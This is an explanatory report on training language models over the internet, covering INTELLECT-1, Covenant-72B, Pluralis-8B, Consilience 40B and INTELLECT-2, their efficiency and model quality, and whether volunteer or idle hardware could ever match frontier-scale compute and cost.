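Contributors who met the minimum of 200 megabits per second processed about 80 batches per minute on average, whatever their bandwidth. Latency seemed to matter more, since the average fell from 98 batches per minute for the closest nodes to 58 for the most distant. The distant nodes also had more consumer cards and no L40S cards, so latency probably explains only part of the difference.

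### What 63 percent efficiency means

Pluralis says its run was 63 percent as efficient as centralized training, measured by the tokens processed for each operation the hardware could theoretically perform. This doesn't measure the quality of the model. The GPUs in the run had a combined peak speed of about 40,000 trillion operations per second and processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per trillion operations at peak speed. The baseline for centralized training is about 6.7, derived from published results for training Llama 3.1 8B on H100s.

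The average also combines stages with different levels of GPU use. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, and its GPUs there were busy 87 and 81 percent of the time. In the five middle stages, where most nodes belonged to contributors, GPUs were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time. Part of this gap was intentional, because Avraham and colleagues kept more nodes in the middle stages than they needed so that departures wouldn't slow the whole pipeline.

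### What the organizers provided

Pluralis supplied 44 nodes, with eight in the first stage, 16 in the last and four in each middle stage. Contributors supplied about 61 more. The first and last stages contained 12 of the model's 32 layers, as well as the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back, and had 30 percent of the run's computing capacity. If Pluralis's GPUs in the middle stages were as fast as those in the first and last, it supplied about 56 percent of the total capacity. It also trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps and averaged all the parameters on its own machines.

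Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed specific Pluralis nodes. It shows that strangers' machines can do a large share of the work, but not that they could have trained the model without a company providing a core of reliable nodes.

Pluralis limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time and reached that limit within two days. Over the whole run, 612 internet addresses asked to join and 208 got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

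Covenant-72B depended less on machines owned by its organizers, but it still needed central services. Nodes didn't send updates to one another directly. Each one uploaded its update to cloud storage run by the company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there. A program called a validator chose which updates to include, using a system called Gauntlet:

1. The validator checks that each node is responding and has the current version of the model.
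2. For some of the nodes, it applies the node's update to the model and measures how much the loss changes on a small amount of text.
3. It compares the improvement on text assigned to that node with the improvement on other text. A node whose update helps more with the other text gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.
4. It ranks the nodes using their scores from this and earlier rounds, and selects up to 20 updates.
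5. The system scales the selected updates to a similar size, so that one extreme update can't dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9. Because of this surplus, another node could quickly replace one that left. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

Gauntlet is a practical way to deal with dishonest participants, because testing an update on a little text takes far less work than repeating the training behind it. But it only checks whether an update helps the model, not whether the node calculated it correctly. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B instead admitted only approved participants.

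### How the runs coped with departures

INTELLECT-1 started with four nodes and grew to 14. If a node sent no signal for six seconds, the others removed it and continued. Adding a node was slower because Prime Intellect paused the entire run for 30 to 60 minutes while the new node downloaded the model. It did this because small jumps in the loss had appeared when nodes joined without a pause. The pauses were acceptable only because new nodes arrived a few days apart. When four of 12 nodes disappeared at once, training became unstable and Prime Intellect went back to a saved copy of the model.

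At least 70 different participants contributed to Covenant-72B. The run completed 6,190 rounds, which would take about three months at 21 minutes each. Fewer nodes took part than Covenant AI had expected, so the run needed more steps to get through the planned amount of text. The developers therefore held the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for 13,500 steps before lowering it further.

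Pluralis-8B had far more turnover, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. This is the best evidence from a public run that training can survive constant departures, although Pluralis's own nodes kept at least four copies of every stage available.

### How good the models are

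None of these projects also trained the same model on the same data in a data center using standard methods. Most comparisons are therefore with existing models, which differ in training text and design.

The closest matches for INTELLECT-1 are Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B from 2023. Like INTELLECT-1, both were trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 4 × 10²² FLOP for LLaMA-7B and 8 × 10²² FLOP for LLaMA-13B. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 percent, compared with 35.1 for LLaMA-7B and 46.9 for LLaMA-13B. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 72.3, below LLaMA-7B (78.2) and LLaMA-13B (81.1).

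INTELLECT-1 thus did about as well as LLaMA-7B overall, despite using about 50% more computation and more recent training data. This suggests some loss of efficiency, but the comparison can't show whether the slow connections caused it. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of computation.

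Covenant-72B is the strongest of the four. The paper *Covenant-72B* reports that the model averaged 69.6 percent over seven tests. LLM360 K2, a centrally trained 65-billion-parameter model, averaged 69.3 percent after training on 1.4 trillion tokens with about 14 percent more computation. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which took about 1.7 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, averaged 71.3 percent.

The choice of training text affected some of these scores. For the final 14 billion tokens, Covenant AI switched to a mixture of higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics, which raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1 percent. Before the switch, Covenant-72B was behind K2, which scored 65.5 percent. Differences in data could easily hide the inefficiency of dividing the work, which took roughly 1.5 times the computation in tests of DiLoCo with eight replicas.

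Consilience 40B did much worse. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes it as the first run on the company's decentralized network, Psyche, and says the run proved that training over internet connections works for large models and datasets. *Covenant-72B* tested a version of Consilience trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The model scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four answers, and 31.1 percent on a set of difficult science questions. LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7 and 45.1 percent with less than a third as much training computation.

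The tested version was last updated on August 14, 2025, according to the Psyche Foundation's listing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nous then moved on to training several new models in parallel, with more emphasis on quality. The data, the optimizer and the choice of checkpoint could all have contributed to the weak scores, so the scores don't prove that the connections were to blame. But Consilience shows that a model can be trained on a trillion tokens over the internet and still score poorly.

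The most controlled comparison, though limited, is between Pluralis-8B and a reference model trained in a data center with the same data, compression and sparse averaging. The reference model reached a slightly lower loss, but its developers stopped it after 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the public run, so the final difference is unknown.

Pluralis-8B's developers also stopped training early, after 60,000 steps of a learning-rate schedule planned for 154,900 steps, or about 1.3 trillion tokens. The model therefore missed the last part of the schedule, when smaller updates usually reduce the loss further. Its final loss of 2.41 shows that training was working, but not how good a fully trained model would be.

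### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores them, for example by checking a mathematical result or running code. The developers then adjust the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

Most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do without communicating with one another. Each machine needs a copy of the parameters and a list of problems, and it sends back only text. It doesn't have to calculate gradients or store AdamW's running averages. A slow machine contributes fewer answers but doesn't delay the others.

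Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used this approach to train a model with 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 512 gigabits, or 64 gigabytes. The time needed to send one copy to a node depends on the node's download speed:

- A typical US home connection, at 316 megabits per second, takes 27 minutes.
- Good home fiber, at 375 megabits per second, takes 23 minutes.
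- A connection at the 200 megabits per second that Pluralis required takes 43 minutes.

In the actual run, sending a new copy to all nodes took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The data went through relay servers, so the training cluster didn't have to send a separate copy to every node.

The answers are tiny in comparison. Each training step used 4,096 of them, 16 for each of 256 problems. If each answer had 10,000 tokens and each token took four bytes, they would total 1.3 gigabits, which one typical home connection could upload in 19 seconds. Averaging a 32-bit gradient for the same model would take each node more than eight hours of uploading per step. Reinforcement learning also suits home connections because nearly all the data flows toward the node, and downloads are usually much faster than uploads.

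Machines also don't have to wait for new parameters, because they can keep writing answers with an older copy while the next one downloads. In INTELLECT-2, answers came from a version of the model at least two steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues tested longer delays on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it learned just as well from answers four steps old. In one of INTELLECT-2's two main experiments, each step took the training cluster about 22 minutes, so a home node that needed 27 minutes to download the new parameters could still stay within four steps.

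Checking the work is easier than in pretraining. Each node sends a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A trusted machine can process a finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token, so it can check the record up to 100 times faster than the node produced the answer. It can also check only a random sample of answers, since nodes don't know which ones it will check. The system also assigns the problems, so nodes can't pick only easy ones.

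### What INTELLECT-2 did and did not decentralize

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model already trained in the usual way. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part in the reinforcement learning. These nodes did about 4.5 times as much computation as the machines that updated the parameters, partly because they had to generate more answers than those machines used. The system discarded problems for which all answers received the same score, because such problems don't show the model which answers to prefer.

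All of INTELLECT-2's updates took place on a trusted central cluster, so the project didn't have to exchange gradients over slow links and doesn't show how to solve that problem. The company reports that the finished model improved on QwQ-32B. During the two-week project, the model became better at mathematics and programming tasks, but it didn't learn to control the length of its reasoning precisely. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this failure to the short training time.

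Larger models would also be harder to handle this way because every node, or small group of nodes, needs a complete copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model requires three 24-gigabyte cards. DeepSeek-V3 would require 56, and a typical home connection would need more than nine hours to download each new copy. Using fewer bits per parameter would reduce both the number of cards and the download time.

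Nous Research has also used its Psyche network for post-training. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company trained the model twice, once centrally and once on 24 Psyche nodes, which averaged 144,000 tokens per second. Prime Intellect returned to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, its next and larger reinforcement learning run.

### Which parts of the argument the runs refute

The runs show that a large model can be pretrained over the internet. Covenant-72B has 73 billion parameters, took almost as much computation to train as K2, and performs about as well. None of the runs averaged full gradients after every step, as the standard method does, so they don't contradict the claim that the standard method fails over the internet.

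They also weaken the premise about unreliable machines. All three runs with published details continued while nodes joined and left, and Pluralis-8B continued through hundreds of departures. But INTELLECT-1 could not handle suddenly losing a third of its nodes, and Pluralis relied on its own machines to keep every stage running.

No run has yet combined a large model with small machines. Covenant-72B used a few powerful servers, while Pluralis-8B used single GPUs to train a model less than an eighth the size. Pluralis-8B has seven stages, which average 1.2 billion parameters each. With stages of that size, Covenant-72B would need about 59 of them, or roughly 900 nodes at 15 per stage. Every piece of text would cross 58 boundaries between stages in each direction, compared with six in Pluralis-8B, and the compression used at those boundaries has so far been tested only on much smaller models.

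The runs also provide little evidence about training with many replicas. INTELLECT-1 averaged at most 14 copies of the model, Covenant-72B at most 20, and Pluralis-8B about 16 per stage. The last stage of Pluralis-8B was slowing down the whole pipeline, but Avraham and colleagues decided not to add nodes there because they expected more copies to drift apart and slow learning by more than the extra speed would gain.

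The training runs completed over the internet so far don't show whether anyone could assemble enough machines for a frontier model. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of them had used about a thousandth of the computation that went into training the largest models.

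## Whether scattered machines could supply a frontier run

Even if compressing data and exchanging it less often solved the communication problem, someone would still have to assemble the machines. Epoch AI considers this harder because it expects engineering to overcome slow links, unreliable machines and the lack of trust between strangers.

### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated the thousandfold gap in December 2025. Covenant-72B, the largest internet run described above, has since finished, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In mid-2026 the largest known run of any kind was still xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap is still about a thousandfold.

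The true gap may be larger, because AI companies rarely publish these figures. Epoch AI finds that the computation used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs of December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A recent statement by Anthropic suggests that many leading models need far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

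The table compares these figures with Covenant-72B. The last column gives the number of home graphics cards that would have to run nonstop for 90 days, if each sustained 50 trillion FLOP per second and no work was wasted.

| Run | Computation | Relative to Covenant-72B | Home graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1× | 1,200 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | At most 10²⁶ | Up to 210× | Up to 260,000 |
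| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000× | 1.3 million |
| Largest runs of December 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10,000× | 13 million |

Estimates of training compute for individual models are rough. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

Better training methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic's model took roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what GPT-3 took in 2020 and a third of what Covenant-72B used. With an equally good method, an internet project could train a much better model than Covenant-72B on the same machines. But companies with data centers can use better methods too, so the frontier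 would also advance.

### Growth of 20 times a year

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If internet runs kept growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, the gap would shrink to a quarter of its size each year. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

The growth rate depends on the period used. A 600,000-fold increase means growth of 20 times a year over four and a half years, but 14 times a year over five. At 14 times a year, closing a thousandfold gap would take almost seven years.

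More recent growth has been much slower. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024 with 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant AI published Covenant-72B 16 months later with eight times as much. That is growth of a little under fivefold a year, about the same as at the frontier. The largest internet run on Epoch AI's December 2025 list used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵. Pluralis-8B came after Covenant-72B and was smaller than both it and INTELLECT-1. These runs are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that the gap is closing.

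### Folding@home's volunteers

To estimate how large a decentralized network could become, Epoch AI looked at existing ones. The largest volunteer computing project is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. At its peak, during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Running at that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and other models of the previous generation.

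Reaching this rate would take about 49,000 home graphics cards at 50 trillion FLOP per second each. Covenant-72B averaged about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second over its roughly 90 days, so Folding@home's peak was about 40 times higher. Epoch AI gives a figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ for Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, which would make Folding@home's peak less than three times Templar's rate. The average from the finished run is the better guide because it reflects the computation that went into a model.

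Folding@home shows that very many people will lend their computers for free, at least in an emergency. Its volunteers' machines could each work on a separate simulation without exchanging data, so one that was slow or went offline for a day didn't hold up the others. Training a model in a pipeline is more demanding, because every stage needs a working node at all times.

### Bitcoin's machines

Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The mining company IREN told investors that adding one exahash per second (10¹⁸ attempts at Bitcoin's puzzle each second) costs $30 million, and the estimate applies that figure to the whole network, which runs at about 943 exahashes per second. Epoch AI calculates that the same amount would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

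This compares budgets, not machines. Bitcoin miners use chips that calculate one fixed function, called SHA-256, and can't train models at all. IREN's assumptions show how much of the $30 million pays for them:

- Mining chips cost $18.90 per terahash per second, or $18.9 million per exahash.
- At 15 joules per terahash, an exahash per second takes 15 megawatts. Buildings and power equipment at $750,000 per megawatt add $11.3 million.

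Almost two-thirds of Bitcoin's $30 billion is therefore in chips that are useless for training. If the whole network were as efficient as IREN assumes, the rest would supply about 14 gigawatts of power. But an AI data center costs about $12 million per megawatt to build, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. That is 16 times as much as IREN's mining sites cost, so owners would have to rebuild much of what they have and then buy the AI chips. They would also end up with large industrial sites, which have little in common with scattered home computers.

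Bitcoin is more useful as an example of how to pay people for computing. Its software gives miners about 450 new coins a day, worth about $400 million over 90 days for every $10,000 of the coin's price. The software can pay strangers automatically because anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly, but nobody has a way to check a gradient with as little computation and as much certainty.

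If contributors are paid in cryptocurrency, someone must also want to buy it. The Covenant-72B project paid participants through the Bittensor blockchain, but fewer joined than its developers expected. Selling access to the finished model could bring in money, but if the parameters are public, others can run the model without paying. Pluralis Research proposes that no participant hold the complete parameters, so that the network could charge for use of the model.

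### How long the growth could last

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also lasted longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as in 2025. Epoch AI says this would let the current rate of growth continue for three to six years.

If internet runs grow 20-fold a year, however, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Epoch AI's range fits fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which internet runs were gaining on frontier runs. That rate determines how quickly the gap closes, but the time until internet runs would exhaust the supply of machines depends on their full 20-fold growth.

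The correction strengthens Epoch AI's doubt that internet runs will catch up this decade. If frontier runs grew fivefold a year, they would be almost 100 times larger after 2.8 years. An internet run with 5,000 times as much computation as in 2025 would then still be about 20 times smaller than the largest runs. If hardware performance per dollar also rose 35 percent a year, the same budget would buy 2.3 times as much computation, narrowing the gap to about eightfold.

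### Idle AI chips

The world has far more AI chips than any single run uses. Epoch AI estimated that the stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 15.7 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with less than 2 percent in the largest data center. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second, then in 90 days about 160,000 of them could do as much computation as training Grok 4 required. That is about 1 percent of the stock, and Epoch AI thinks a significant share of the world's chips could be idle for long periods.

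These chips would make much better nodes than home computers, since many sit in servers with fast internal links. But a decentralized project would have to persuade their owners to lend or rent them out for months, competing with every other customer. Epoch AI itself thinks a project is unlikely to be able to use more than a fraction of them.

The world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly, though more slowly than frontier runs. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, each one will need a larger share of that stock than the last, and it will be harder for a network that relies on spare capacity to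 keep up.

### What the losses cost

A decentralized project needs more chips than a data center to train an equally good model. Measurements from the runs and experiments described earlier allow a rough estimate for a job that takes 1,000 chips in a data center:

| Added loss | Factor | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (data center) | – | 1,000 |
| Lower efficiency, as in Pluralis-8B (63 percent) | 1.6× | 1,600 |
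| Dividing the work among eight replicas | 1.5× | 2,400 |
| 100-fold compression of activations | About 3× | 7,100 |

A project avoids the last loss only if each of its nodes can hold the whole model. The factors come from separate tests on small models, and multiplying them assumes that the losses don't affect one another. With thousands of replicas instead of eight, the total would be much higher.

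Volunteers already own their machines, but they still pay for the electricity that wasted computing uses. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts. Running one at that power for 90 days takes about 970 kilowatt-hours, which costs $165 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the 1.3 million cards that match Grok 4's computation, the total is about $210 million.

That assumes no loss of quality. The penalties for eight replicas and for compression together multiply the computation by 4.5, which raises the electricity bill to about $950 million. Magic reports spending about $4 million on a run of roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with NVIDIA's GB200 chips. At the same rate, Grok 4's computation would cost about $1.3 billion in a data center, including the use of the chips. A project using home machines would therefore save little even if contributors donated their hardware, and would probably cost more than a data center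 run if it had to pay for the hardware.

Epoch AI likewise expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centers. The approach makes more sense for groups that can attract donated machines but can't raise the money for a cluster.

### What 11 racks can do

A modest cluster can supply more computation than the largest internet runs have used. In August 2026, the open research project Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that the run used 11 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks and would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's computation, but almost 200 times less than Grok 4's.

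Pretraining of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model finished early. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the end date, but *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining ended on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens. The team had 768 chips and planned for about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve.

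At Epoch AI's price of about $3 million per rack, the equipment would cost $33 million. A foundation set up by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing time to Marin. At Magic's rate, the run would have cost about $7 million. Matching the run's computation in 80 days would take about 7,800 home graphics cards with no losses, or 35,000 with the 4.5-fold penalty.

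Folding@home, the largest volunteer network in history, would supply almost eight times as much computation as Marin's run if it sustained its peak rate for 100 days. After the same penalty, that would be equivalent to less than twice the computation of Marin's run. The network could train a model about as well as 20 racks in a data center.

The cluster was also easier to run. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says that ten people work full-time on Marin and that the system recovers from hardware failures automatically, so the team didn't set up an alarm system for on-call staff. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model was much more trouble. The team, which then had only one full-time employee, started that run on chips that their owner could reclaim at any time, and eventually moved it to a stable cluster. Hall also describes sudden jumps in the loss in that run, so unreliable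 machines were only part of the problem.

Marin's design would be especially hard to move to home connections. Each batch contained 46.1 million tokens, so the run comes to about 390,000 steps, or one every 18 seconds on average. Averaging a full 32-bit gradient that often would require each replica to upload about 1.9 terabits per second. Huxiu reports that even inside the racks, the team had to write its own software to move tokens between experts. The software drops the excess when some experts receive too many tokens, and in earlier experiments the share of tokens dropped rose from about 7 to 40 percent as texts grew longer. The team therefore began with short texts, which kept the share to about 3 percent.

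### Why companies lay private fiber

Large companies have money for chips but may struggle to find enough electricity in one place. A 10-gigawatt site would use more power than the largest US power plant can produce. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, and that utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Splitting a run across several sites lets a company use smaller amounts of spare power in different regions.

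Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI's example model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. The required bandwidth follows from the deadline:

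1. The run needs about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each one.
2. An exchange may add at most 5 percent to each step, or about 0.25 seconds.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber.
4. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second can carry it in 0.19 seconds, for a total of about 0.22 seconds with the delay.

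One petabit is 1,000 terabits, and each link would carry as much data as 88 million typical US home connections can upload. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, including $290 million to lay the fiber. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, not counting the chips. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on a run has no reason to accept a slow connection when a fast one adds so little to the cost.

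Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single sites where they can get enough power. Splitting a run across sites adds network links that can fail, requires permits in many places, and may not work for training methods that need heavy communication.

Some projects already use parts of this approach. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, with around 1,500 GPUs in each. The run was over 96 percent as fast as one with 3,072 GPUs in a single data center. Internet2, which runs a network for US universities, has built a separate 57.6-terabit connection for AI research between two data centers 300 kilometers apart. StorageReview reports that the company WhiteFiber reached 111.2 terabits per second over 83 kilometers, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds.

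Core Automation's run in November 2026 used a much slower link, which carried 25 gigabits per second between clusters about 9,000 miles apart. At that distance, a signal in fiber takes at least 72 milliseconds each way.

| Connection | Bandwidth | Equivalent in typical US home uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design, between neighboring sites | 6 Pbit/s | 88 million |
| WhiteFiber | 111.2 Tbit/s | 1.6 million |
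| Internet2 | 57.6 Tbit/s | 850,000 |
| Core Automation | 25 Gbit/s | 370 |

Core Automation's link is closest to the conditions of decentralized training, but it is still far from a home connection. In Epoch AI's DeepSeek-V3 example, each replica needed 1.3 terabits per second to finish in 90 days. A 25-gigabit link would be enough if developers cut the traffic 52-fold, and they have already made much larger cuts on smaller models. A home upload speed of 68 megabits per second would require a 19,000-fold cut.

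The machines at each end matter as much as the connection between them. A cluster can hold an entire replica of the model, so sites only have to exchange gradients or parameter changes. A home computer with one graphics card could not hold a replica, so it would also have to send activations over its slow connection. With two clusters, only two replicas need to be averaged, which reduces quality only slightly, and the same staff can look after every machine.
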